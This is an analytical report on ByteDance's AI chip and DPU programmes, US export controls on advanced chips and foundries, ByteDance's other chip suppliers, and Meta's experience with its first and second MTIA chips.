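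Another candidate is the AI processor that ByteDance was planning with Broadcom in 2024, which TSMC, not Samsung, was supposed to make. Reuters mentioned that project in its February story but didn't say whether SeedChip grew out of it. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs*, from May 2026, treats the two as one project, dating SeedChip to 2024 and linking it to TSMC. The article is weak evidence, though, because it assumes that ByteDance has no chip design teams of its own, three months after several outlets reported that those teams had more than 1,000 people.

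If the two chips are the same, the schedule looks doubtful. A foundry needs months to turn a finished design into samples, so samples in March would have required a tape-out around the turn of the year. Tom's Hardware still expected the tape-out in May. LatePost's "this year" fits either date. The project may have been delayed by several months, or Tom's Hardware may have been repeating old information.

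The production target was ambitious. With samples arriving at the end of March, ByteDance would have had nine months to test them, prepare the software and make 100,000 chips. Analysts say it usually takes 18 to 24 months to get from tape-out to mass production, so even a chip taped out on the first day of 2026 would not reach mass production until the second half of 2027. Faster schedules are possible, since Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, but that chip was much simpler and used ordinary memory.

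There is no published count of how many SeedChips have been made. The chip could still be worth producing, perhaps for smaller models or for tasks that don't need an immediate response. But the February targets were presumably based on the chip performing as planned, and ByteDance now has less reason to order 350,000 of them. On 30 June, 鲍 still gave both production figures as the company's plan. These match the February figures, so 鲍 seems to have been repeating the Reuters story rather than confirming that production was on course.

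### The "first-pass" claims

Three days after the Reuters report, 鍾 relayed the unnamed source's claim that several of the team's designs had succeeded at their first tape-out. Nine months later, LatePost reported that a chip had underperformed. Both accounts can be true, and they probably concern different chips.

The AI chip could have disappointed even if it was a first-pass success. Engineers check that the first samples do what the designers specified, which includes giving correct answers and communicating with memory. A chip specified with too little bandwidth would still pass. The imaginary chip with four arrays would be a first-pass success even though it writes 50 tokens a second and leaves 98% of its arithmetic capacity unused. Immature software and models that have outgrown the design would not count against it either. Badly missing a clock or power target might, depending on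 how strictly the team uses the term "first-pass success".

By the end of June, 鲍 had linked the claims more closely to the AI chip than the original February source had. 鲍 introduced SeedChip in the same sentence that mentioned several first-pass tape-outs and early chips in mass deployment. A reader could easily conclude that SeedChip had already succeeded, which the February source had not said.

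## The data processing unit Shi also led

ByteDance's data processing unit (DPU), which Shi also led, was in large-scale use by July 2022, four years before the company's AI chip reached tape-out. ByteDance has published little about the DPU, and the available performance figures come from the company, which doesn't state the test conditions.

### A packet and a disk write

A cloud provider usually rents out a server as several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and often belong to different customers. The provider has to keep those customers' traffic apart. *Architecture Matters*, a white paper from AMD, which sells DPUs, explains that public clouds run isolation, security and metering functions in every server.

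Suppose that a customer's virtual machine sends a packet to another of the customer's machines, on a different server. Without a DPU, this happens:

1. The virtual machine puts the packet in memory that it shares with a virtual switch, a program on the server's main processor.
2. The virtual switch checks the packet against the customer's security rules and counts it towards any speed limit.
3. It looks up which physical server holds the destination machine. It then wraps the packet in a second one, which carries that server's address and a label for the customer's private network.
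4. An ordinary network card sends the wrapped packet. The virtual switch on the other server unwraps and delivers it.

Steps 2 and 3 use processor time. If they take 900 cycles per packet (an assumption for illustration), a 3 GHz core can handle about 3.3 million packets a second, so a server handling 10 million a second needs three cores for these steps alone.

A DPU replaces the network card and is itself a small computer. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, has 16 Arm processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and its own operating system, according to *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering particle-physics data. In one of its two modes, all traffic entering or leaving the server goes through it. The virtual machine still puts its packet in memory, but the DPU fetches the packet and does steps 2 and 3 itself.

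It does most of this in specialised circuits, which look up stored instructions for each connection. The first packet of a new connection has no stored instructions, so software works out where to send it and stores the instructions. Later packets then go straight through the hardware. Huawei describes this division of labour in its developer documentation for Kunpeng, its server processor brand.

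Disk requests follow a similar route, because a customer's virtual disk is normally in a separate storage cluster. Suppose a database writes 4 kilobytes. Without a DPU, a storage program on the main processor finds out which storage machines hold that part of the disk, sends them the data and waits for confirmation. With a DPU, the DPU appears to the server as an ordinary local drive and contacts the storage machines itself. *Affordable HPC* (2024) describes one such function, called SNAP. The main processor only has to run the database and a disk driver.

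### Capacity to sell

Cloud providers charge for processor cores, so they earn nothing from the cores they use themselves. If a provider reserves eight of a server's 96 cores for networking, storage and management, it can sell 88. If a DPU took over all that work, the provider could sell all 96, or 9% more. Across 10,000 servers, that would add 80,000 cores, the number it could sell from about 900 servers without DPUs. The provider would also have to pay for 10,000 DPUs and their electricity, which would reduce the gain.

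China Telecom's cloud business, 天翼云, makes the same argument for its own DPU, which it says frees the whole server for customers and makes cloud servers easier to sell. It gives no figure for the extra sales. (It does say that network latency fell by 300%, which is impossible, so its percentages need some caution.)

A DPU also lets the provider rent out a whole physical server, known as a bare-metal server. The customer then controls everything on the main processor, so the provider can't rely on a virtual switch there to enforce its rules, but it can use the DPU instead. *FlatProxy* (2023), a paper on networking for cloud applications, describes this as complete isolation between applications and cloud infrastructure.

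### ByteDance's own DPU

Elastic Bare Metal servers were the first DPU-based product that ByteDance is known to have sold. Pandaily's *ByteDance Opens Server Products Based on DPU Board for External Businesses* cites a Jiemian News report of 15 July 2022 that Volcano Engine had opened the servers to outside customers. Volcano Engine had begun work on the DPU in early 2020 and launched the first generation in 2021.

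That generation had a network bandwidth of 32 gigabits a second. It could forward 10 million packets and handle about 300,000 storage operations a second. Pandaily prints the last two numbers as "1000W" and "30W", where W stands for *wan*, the Chinese unit of ten thousand, not watts.

The report does not give the size of the packets or disk operations, which makes the figures hard to interpret. At 32 gigabits a second, the card could handle only 2.7 million full-size packets of 1,500 bytes each second. It could reach 10 million only if the packets averaged 400 bytes or less.

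Similar figures are available for other Chinese companies' first DPUs. Intel (2023) published those for Baidu's Taihang DPU 1.0 in a collection of case studies, and 天翼云 (2022) presented its own at an industry conference.

| First-generation DPU | Date | Packets a second | Storage operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 2021 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Baidu | published 2023 | 10 million | 200,000 |
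| China Telecom | September 2022 | 40 million | 600,000 |

All of these figures come from the makers or, in Baidu's case, from a supplier, and the tests may have differed. Still, ByteDance's first attempt looks respectable but unexceptional. Pandaily noted that it trailed the best in the industry, but called its large-scale use within a year a great achievement. Pandaily also reported that the DPU had helped Volcano Engine supply extra servers within minutes during Douyin's Spring Festival events.

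Later generations have no comparable figures and no published latency. Most of the evidence that the DPU is still in production comes from product pages. BestHub, a site that collects technical articles, lists the DPU in Volcano Engine's second-generation bare-metal servers and third-generation cloud servers. Volcano Engine's product news shows third-generation cloud and bare-metal servers on general sale and some fourth-generation cloud servers open to invited testers.

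The best evidence that customers use the DPU servers is in Volcano Engine's troubleshooting pages. Its server documentation, which includes security fixes from 2026, has an article on avoiding occasional disk freezes on "third-generation DPU" server types and another on cloud disks that fail to appear on DPU servers running old versions of Ubuntu. A company has no reason to write such articles about servers that customers don't use. Volcano Engine numbers its servers by generation, so "third-generation DPU" probably means third-generation servers that contain a DPU. The phrase doesn't establish that ByteDance has made three generations of the DPU itself.

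It is also unclear whether ByteDance designed the main chip. Pandaily calls the product a "self-developed DPU board", but a company can design a board around chips it buys. Intel says Baidu's "self-developed" DPU used Intel's server processors and FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. China Telecom's DPU 1.0 also combined an FPGA with a processor. ByteDance may well have done the same in 2021 and moved to its own chip later. By February 2026, press reports listed the DPU among the chip team's four product lines, but no public account mentions a tape-out or a foundry for it.

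### DPUs in AI clusters

An AI cluster must move a lot of data before it can start computing. The 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 300 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A server needs at least 75 seconds to load it over a 32-gigabit-per-second connection, the speed of ByteDance's first DPU. At 320 gigabits per second, it needs 7.5 seconds if the storage cluster can keep up. The faster connection lets an operator start more copies of the model sooner when demand for a chatbot suddenly rises.

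*Gryphon* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the gateways that connect ByteDance's data centres to one another and to the outside world. To isolate thousands of customers and services from one another on the platform behind Doubao, ByteDance has to install huge numbers of forwarding and access rules. In the older gateways, the tables for these rules, together with other tables, nearly filled the switching chip's memory. Average memory use was 97.4% in one critical part of the chip.

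ByteDance's engineers solved this by adding DPUs, which have much more memory. Each gateway combines a switching chip with four DPUs and forwards 1.6 terabits a second. Going through a DPU adds about 8 microseconds on average. More than 99.9% of traffic is handled in hardware, and the rest goes to the DPUs' processor cores. ByteDance had been running the design for over a year, on hundreds of machines.

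These are the most detailed DPU figures that ByteDance has published, but they describe gateways that use AMD's Pensando DPUs, not Shi's product, and Shi did not co-write the paper. Xu and colleagues found that the design used 21% less power than commercial FPGA-based gateways of the same size and speed, and that its hardware cost 14% less. They do not explain why ByteDance bought DPUs when it had its own. The gateway's four DPUs share 1.6 terabits a second, so each must carry 400 gigabits, more than 12 times the bandwidth of ByteDance's 2021 card. Perhaps the company had no DPU fast enough when it designed the gateway.

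DPUs can also carry some of the traffic between AI servers. Much of it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving the operating system at each step. Dedicated RDMA networks are fast but difficult to share among cloud customers. *Alibaba Stellar* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's network, argues that the performance of shared RDMA directly affects the training and running of language models.

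Volcano Engine calls its version vRDMA. Volcano Engine's *Unlock Cloud‑Level RDMA Performance with Volcengine’s vRDMA*, which BestHub's *Volcano Engine Developer Services* page dates to 4 June 2025, lists a bandwidth of up to 320 gigabits a second, latency as low as 5 microseconds and up to 50 million messages a second. It also reports that vRDMA cut the delay before a language model's second token by about half compared with ordinary networking.

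That last result probably comes from systems in which one server processes the prompt and another generates the answer. The second server can't continue until it receives the first one's KV cache. Moving a one-gigabyte cache takes 250 milliseconds at 32 gigabits a second and 25 at 320. But the post doesn't describe the test, and its headline figures for bandwidth, latency and message rate are the company's best cases. It also doesn't mention the DPU, and attributes the results to a fast virtual switch and a new congestion control method. The switch may run on ByteDance's DPU, on some other card or partly on the main processor, so the post doesn't establish that 5 microseconds is the latency of Shi's DPU.

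### Two very different records

Volcano Engine launched its public cloud in December 2021 (Shih, 2021, *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine moves into public cloud infrastructure game*). ByteDance said at the time that it would offer its own servers, DPUs and AI chips to outside customers, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field*. Seven months later, customers could rent a server with the DPU. In 2026, Volcano Engine's documentation still listed all its accelerator servers under GPU headings, and the AI chip had only just reached tape-out.

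The DPU's record is good evidence that ByteDance can bring hardware from development into commercial use. Engineers had to make the boards reliable, write drivers for several operating systems, fit the product into servers with both Intel and AMD processors, and then support paying customers. An AI accelerator requires the same work. The DPU may be one of the unnamed early projects that, according to the source quoted in February, had gone into mass production.

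The DPU work is much weaker evidence that the same people can design a competitive AI chip. A DPU doesn't need large arrays of multipliers or a compiler that schedules every movement of a model's data. Packet formats and disk commands also change slowly, so a sound design will probably still be useful three years later. If the first DPU did use FPGAs, the engineers could have corrected mistakes in its circuits without paying for another tape-out.

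The two products also face different competition. A DPU is worthwhile if it does its work more cheaply than the processor cores it frees, so even a mediocre one can pay for itself. An AI chip is worthwhile only if it compares well with accelerators that ByteDance could buy from companies that specialize in them.

It is unclear how much credit Shi deserves for the DPU, because he may have built the team from the start or taken over a product that already worked. In 2022 the DPU belonged to an innovation centre within Volcano Engine's cloud business, and insiders told Jiemian that the team was fairly small and had looser financial targets than other projects. In its account, Pandaily does not name the team's leader. Shi was at ByteDance by then, but the coverage first connects him with the DPU in February 2026.

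Shi's departure is probably a smaller threat to the DPU than to the AI chip. The DPU already has customers, and the engineers who maintain it know what the next version has to do. The AI chip's successor still has to meet expectations that the first design missed.

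## The successor chip and ByteDance's other supplies

ByteDance has not announced a name, specification or date for the successor to its disappointing chip. TechNode's summary of the LatePost report mentions only that the team is working on it.

ByteDance seems willing to keep paying for the work. On 2 December 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. AsiaOne's version of the report, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), cites two sources who said that ByteDance planned to spend more on its own AI chips but gave no amount. The three companies had not decided how much to move because they didn't yet know how strictly Washington would enforce its latest rules. "Its own AI chips" could also include the first chip, so the extra money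 may not all go to the successor.

The successor will probably contribute little before 2028. If the engineers had sent a finished design to a foundry on 13 November 2026, the day TechNode relayed LatePost's report, the usual 18 to 24 months would put mass production between May and November 2028. The design was still in development then, so the real date is presumably later. The team might save some time by reusing the first chip's compiler and drivers, but only if the two designs are similar.

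### A chip like Groq's

They may not be similar. By May 2026 The Information, an American technology news outlet, had reported that ByteDance was developing an inference chip structured like Groq's "language processing units". It cited three people with knowledge of the project.

Groq's original design keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip itself. Its first chip could read that memory at about 80 terabytes a second, more than 50 times as fast as the imaginary chip in the earlier example, but the memory held only about 230 megabytes. A model with 300 billion parameters, at one byte each, would need more than 1,300 of these chips for its weights alone, and the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

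ByteDance may be hoping that a different kind of memory will help. The Information's sources said it was working closely with Innostar, a Chinese memory company, to integrate Innostar's technology into the new chip. ByteDance's Singapore company Picoheart holds a stake in Innostar. If that technology let each chip hold, for example, ten times as much, about 130 chips could store the same model. Tom's Hardware pointed out that ByteDance might also not need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The same article treats the Groq-like chip and ByteDance's central processor as one project, which is probably a mistake, since only the central processor runs general software.

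No source links the Groq-like chip to the successor that LatePost mentioned. They could be the same chip, since both were in-house AI chips in development in 2026. But the Groq-like project was under way by May, months before anyone reported that the first chip had fallen short, so it may have started as a parallel project. LatePost also described the first chip as modelled on Google's TPU, so a second TPU-style design would be a more natural successor. If ByteDance is developing both a Groq-like chip and a TPU-style one, its engineers have to write software for two quite different designs.

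### How US rules score a chip

ByteDance needs a foundry for whichever design it chooses, and US export rules restrict which foundries can make the chip. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines TPP as a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

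The imaginary chip in the earlier example did 131 trillion operations a second. If it works with 16-bit numbers, its score is:

131.07 × 16 = about 2,097

Many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but that would not change the score, because 262.14 × 8 is also 2,097. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a score of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, about seven and a half times as much.

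A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with newer, three-dimensional transistors. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the same TPP thresholds. A second category, 3A090.b, covers some slower or less dense chips.

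With a score of 2,097, the imaginary chip is well under 4,800 but over 1,600, so its size decides the matter:

| Area of the chip | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 354 mm² | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| about 354 to 655 mm² | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| more than about 655 mm² | less than 3.2 | neither |

The designers could take the chip out of both categories by making it larger and filling the extra area with on-chip memory, which adds nothing to TPP. Memory bandwidth, which limited the imaginary chip to 50 tokens a second, doesn't count towards TPP either, so a chip below the thresholds can still run a chatbot quite well.

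### The November rule and foreign foundries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use a low score to get an advanced chip made abroad. A BIS interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has made that much harder. BIS released the rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November, the day it took effect. TechNode's summary of LatePost's report came out three days before the release, so the rule did not cause the first chip's poor performance.

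Despite the title, part of the rule concerns foundries. It builds on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which told foundries to presume that advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, lists three ways to overcome that presumption:

1. The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorized".
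2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests to its capabilities.
3. A packaging company on another BIS list does the packaging.

A Chinese designer that was not on the first list could use the second or third way. The November rule closes both to designers located in China, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The wording that The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes applies the presumption to "any logic integrated circuit" made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below that meets certain transistor counts. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.)

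ByteDance can hardly use the first way on its own. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), companies can count as authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States. The approved list contains no mainland Chinese company.

The Singapore unit that employs many of ByteDance's chip designers doesn't solve this problem. BIS considers a designer's location and its ultimate parent separately, and the new restrictions also apply to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing is therefore restricted on both grounds. Any advantage the arrangement gave ByteDance in 2025 has probably gone.

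If the imaginary chip measured 700 square millimetres, its performance density of about 3.0 would keep it out of both categories. But TSMC would still have to presume that the chip was restricted and apply for a licence before making it for ByteDance on a 16-nanometre process.

ByteDance might find it easier to get permission for a much faster Nvidia chip than for its own processor. Since January, BIS has considered licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 that ship from the United States, and sets a presumption of denial for exports from other countries. A processor that TSMC or Samsung made for ByteDance would normally ship from Taiwan or South Korea.

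### TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

TSMC reacted within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the company told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained US export licences. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips have no HBM and don't need advanced packaging, which places memory and processors very close together. The information comes from two people familiar with the matter. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules and does not comment on rumours.

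Google's early TPUs give some idea of what is still allowed. The first, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip with ordinary memory, so a similar design might be acceptable. TPU v3, which resembles the hypothetical chip, used a 16-nanometre process and HBM, so a similar design would need a licence. A Groq-style chip avoids HBM and perhaps advanced packaging, but at 28 nanometres each chip would hold less memory than at newer nodes, so ByteDance would need even more of them.

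TSMC's checks also cover customers' parent companies, major shareholders and overseas subsidiaries. According to one source, some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters does not name them, so this is not evidence that ByteDance was among them.

The suspension extends beyond AI chips, so the rule could also delay ByteDance's central processor and any advanced chips for video or networking. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC also held shipments to some designers outside China while it checked their compliance.

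Samsung, the other foreign candidate, was negotiating with ByteDance in February to manufacture SeedChip. The talks included access to HBM, according to City AM's *Tiktok parent Bytedance joins race to build in-house AI chips*. Neither company has confirmed a contract. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung, like TSMC, had suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while it applied for licences, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). Samsung's customers include Kunlun, the AI chip unit of ByteDance's rival Baidu. The Financial Times expected Washington to license consumer chips, such as phone processors, but a data-centre accelerator is much closer to the controls' intended target.

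That leaves SMIC, China's largest foundry, as the most realistic manufacturer. It doesn't need the new approvals to serve a Chinese customer, but Reuters' sources said in December that Chinese production could not keep up with demand and that SMIC had faced limits on expanding output. ByteDance would compete for SMIC's output with the Chinese companies that sell it chips.

If ByteDance designed the successor for TSMC or Samsung, moving it to SMIC would also take time. Foundries have different rules for the size and spacing of circuits, so engineers would have to redo the physical layout and test it again, and the resulting chip could be larger or slower. The coverage does not identify the foundry that ByteDance had in mind before November.

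### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

The rest of the November rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American rules had stopped them from buying the best Nvidia chips, but many believed they could still lawfully use those chips in overseas data centres. BIS wrote in its statement of 16 November, on its *News and Updates* page, that existing restrictions must not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

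BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

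*BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed twelve million. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips per rack, would also exceed it, as would 5,723 of the imaginary chip. A company that trains large models normally needs far more computing than this.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also interprets a rule from 2023 as covering any foreign site where a Chinese company directly or indirectly bought the chips or uses more than half of the computing power. It argues that the rule always meant this, so some suppliers may already have broken it without realizing. ByteDance can't simply buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary either, because exporters need licences for such sales, as BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance dated 31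 May.

The limit does not apply to computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest content, products or services according to users' behaviour. The software that chooses videos on TikTok fits this description well. If ByteDance's suppliers file the necessary report with BIS, the company may be able to keep using Nvidia chips abroad for recommendations. But it couldn't use the same capacity to train Doubao's model or answer Doubao's users, because the exemption requires exclusive use. The new limit also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, since nobody has exported the chips in them.

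The rule has already affected smaller companies. Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and that Moonshot AI had warned that major releases might take more than a year instead of six months. ByteDance has more money and more suppliers, but the coverage gives no figure for its overseas computing, so it is hard to estimate how much it could lose.

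### Other suppliers

Inside China, ByteDance will rely mainly on other companies' chips. Reuters calls Huawei and Cambricon its "long-standing" suppliers, but neither Reuters nor ByteDance gives quantities. The US government put both suppliers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, years before the November rule, so the rule changes little about how they make chips. It does affect how many other customers want those chips. Tencent, for instance, is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and one source expected Huawei to remain its largest.

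ByteDance has also trained models on Chinese chips, though it doesn't say who made them. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training its large models, said in Beijing on 3 December that ByteDance had pre-trained its open-source Seed-OSS models entirely on Chinese hardware, according to IT之家. Zhu expected to do larger training runs on the next generation of chips. This suggests that Chinese chips can train models as well as run them, although Seed-OSS was not one of the company's largest models, and Zhu admitted that ByteDance was still well behind the leading laboratories.

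The most specific order is a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a GPU developer in Shanghai (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). That is half the 100,000 SeedChips ByteDance had hoped to make in 2026, though comparing their computing power would require both chips' specifications. A week earlier, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) reported analysts' view that Iluvatar was the second-tier Chinese chipmaker most likely to benefit from ByteDance's spending. The coverage does not report that any of the 50,000 chips have arrived. Iluvatar is a Chinese designer, so the November rule would interrupt the order if the company still relies on a foreign foundry for advanced chips.

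ByteDance is working with Qualcomm on a different kind of chip. Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance speed up development of a central processor and secure foundry capacity. Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, also mentioned Qualcomm's help with foundry capacity but presented the project as a way to replace Nvidia. Udinmwen was probably describing the same central processor, which could replace chips from Intel or AMD but not an AI accelerator.

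The partnership may still help with the successor chip. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek were all on BIS's original list of approved designers. If one of them designed a custom chip for ByteDance, it could attest that the chip was below the thresholds, and the foundry would not have to presume it was above them. But a chip above the thresholds would still need a licence, and it is unclear whom BIS would treat as the designer if ByteDance did most of the work and a partner finished it.

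Broadcom's 2024 project with ByteDance is now mainly of historical interest, since there is no public record of a finished product.

Both American and Chinese policy make Nvidia's position in China uncertain. The January policy allows the United States to license H200 sales if, among other conditions, an independent American laboratory has tested the chips and the sale doesn't reduce the supply for US customers. But in May, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese government had banned H200 purchases. In December, Reuters reported that ByteDance's 2027 budget still included Nvidia, but didn't separate purchases from rented computing.

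| Supplier | Product and quantity | Status | Effect of the November rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | AI processor; no quantity | Reported plan from 2024; no known product | TSMC would need a licence or Broadcom's attestation |
| Qualcomm | Help with a central processor; no quantity | Reported collaboration | Possible delay if the chip uses an advanced foreign process |
| Iluvatar CoreX | At least 50,000 inference chips | Reported plan; no known delivery | Depends on the foundry |
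| Huawei | AI chips; quantity unpublished | Existing supplier; more purchases planned | More competition for the chips |
| Cambricon | AI chips; quantity unpublished | Existing supplier; more purchases planned | More competition for the chips |
| Nvidia, in China | H200 or similar; quantity unpublished | US licence needed; reported Chinese ban | No direct change |
| Nvidia, abroad | Rented computing; quantity unpublished | In the 2027 budget; ByteDance reportedly cutting it | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, except for recommendations |

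None of these arrangements has a contract that both companies have publicly confirmed. Only Huawei and Cambricon have a reported history of supplying AI chips to ByteDance and a reported plan to continue.

### The effect of a late chip

In the short run, ByteDance's main loss from a late in-house chip will probably be the projected saving on inference rather than computing power. Its services already run on other chips, and the first design was never going to replace those quickly. If each of the 100,000 planned SeedChips had matched the imaginary chip, together they would have had about 210 million TPP, roughly as much as 13,200 H100s. That would have been a useful but modest amount for a company that planned to spend 85 billion yuan on AI processors in a single year.

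The November rule has made the chip less valuable as an extra source of supply. Chips made by TSMC or Samsung would add to the computing available in China, but if only SMIC can make them, the wafers have to come from the same limited production that other Chinese chip companies want. ByteDance would avoid paying its suppliers' profit margin and get circuits that suit its own models, but China would have no more advanced wafers than before, whether the successor arrived in 2027 or 2028.

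There is also a good argument for ByteDance having its own chip. A company without its own design can't buy wafers and has to wait for whatever Huawei or Cambricon will sell it. Tencent and Alibaba now want more Chinese chips too, and Alibaba plans to spend more on its in-house chip unit, T-Head. If the shortage lasts until 2028, ByteDance could fall behind Alibaba simply because it has no chip of its own for a foundry to make.

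Even if the successor can only do inference, it could help with training, because every request it handled would free some time on a more capable chip. This matters more now that overseas Nvidia computing, which Chinese companies have depended on most for training, is harder to rent. For this purpose, a fairly slow chip that SMIC can make in large numbers would be more useful to ByteDance than an excellent one that needs a licence.

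## What happened at Google, Meta and Tesla

A chip programme can survive a weak first chip or the loss of its leader, so the news about Shi may be less serious than it sounds. Google, Meta and Tesla all design AI chips for their own use, and between them they have been through both setbacks. Because these are three chosen cases, they show what can happen but not how often. They may also make such programmes look sturdier than they are, because companies publish papers about chips that succeed, while abandoned programmes may leave hardly any public record.

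### Meta's weak start

Meta designed its first AI chip in 2020, according to Paul and Nellis of Reuters. The chip, part of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) programme, was designed to run inference on recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts each user sees. Meta already had some experience with specialised chips, having relied heavily on an Intel inference accelerator before switching to GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

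Meta planned to install its own inference chip widely in 2022. Executives cancelled the rollout and instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year, according to a source in a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail (2023). A later Reuters story, Interaksyon's *Meta begins testing its first in-house AI training chip* (2025), adds that the chip had "flopped" in a small test deployment.

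Neither story names the chip, but it was almost certainly the first MTIA. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* calls that chip defunct and notes that Meta had decided not to use it widely. Paul and Nellis also link the cancelled rollout to the MTIA programme.

The chip used only 25 watts, and Meta said that it ran simple and moderately complex models more efficiently than competing chips did. But it performed poorly on the most complex models, and TechInsights judged it mediocre overall. This weakness mattered because, as Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023) explains, the company's recommendation models were getting larger and more complex.

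Meta's position in 2022 was similar to ByteDance's now. It had a finished design that performed worse than it had hoped and was starting on a successor. Meta may have been slightly further along, since it had tried its chip in a small deployment and nobody has reported whether ByteDance did the same.

### The second attempt

Two years later, Meta was using an MTIA chip to choose content for Facebook and Instagram. Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip*, describe this successor, MTIA 2i. They presented the paper at ISCA, a computer architecture conference where Meta had described the first chip in 2023. They compare the two designs:

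| | MTIA 1 | MTIA 2i |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock speed | 0.8 GHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 102 trillion | 354 trillion |
| Shared on-chip memory | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 0.8 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s |
| Bandwidth of external memory | 176 GB/s | 205 GB/s |
| Typical power | 25 W | 65 W |

Overall performance tripled, although the chip was only 13% larger. Meta kept a cheap type of external memory instead of using HBM, and focused on the memory inside the chip, doubling its size and more than tripling its speed. This works well if the data a model needs at any moment fits into 256 megabytes, because the chip then seldom has to wait for the slow external memory.

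Meta's engineers also doubled the bandwidth between the multipliers and their local memory, and cut the time needed to start a job by up to 80%. Some of their other additions have done little so far. For instance, the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model's weights, which could in theory double its speed. But Meta's models often become less accurate when engineers set enough weights to zero, so the company does not use the feature widely.

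A server with 24 of Meta's MTIA 2i chips performs about as well as the company's server with eight GPUs. For the models Meta has moved to the chip, buying and running the hardware costs 44% less on average than with GPUs. On nine production models, the chip did between 1.33 and 2.1 times as much work per dollar as GPUs, but only between 0.8 and 1.21 times as much per watt. GPUs were more energy-efficient for four of the nine. These are Meta's own measurements, but the company had good reason to make them carefully because it was deciding where to run models that earn much of its advertising revenue.

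One of Meta's five most important recommendation models at first did only half as much work per dollar on MTIA 2i as on GPUs. Eight months later, it did 1.8 times as much, even though the model had become almost seven times as complex. Engineers achieved this on the same chip, mainly by merging operations, grouping hundreds of small ones together and scheduling jobs in a better order.

The engineers also adapted the model to the chip. One proposed change would have cut throughput by 90% because some of the model's data would no longer have fit in on-chip memory. They found another change that improved the model's predictions by a similar amount and kept the data on the chip. ByteDance could do the same, since it designs both Doubao's model and the chip. A result "below expectations" would be much less serious in the first month of testing than in the eighth, but TechNode's summary doesn't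 say when ByteDance measured its chip.

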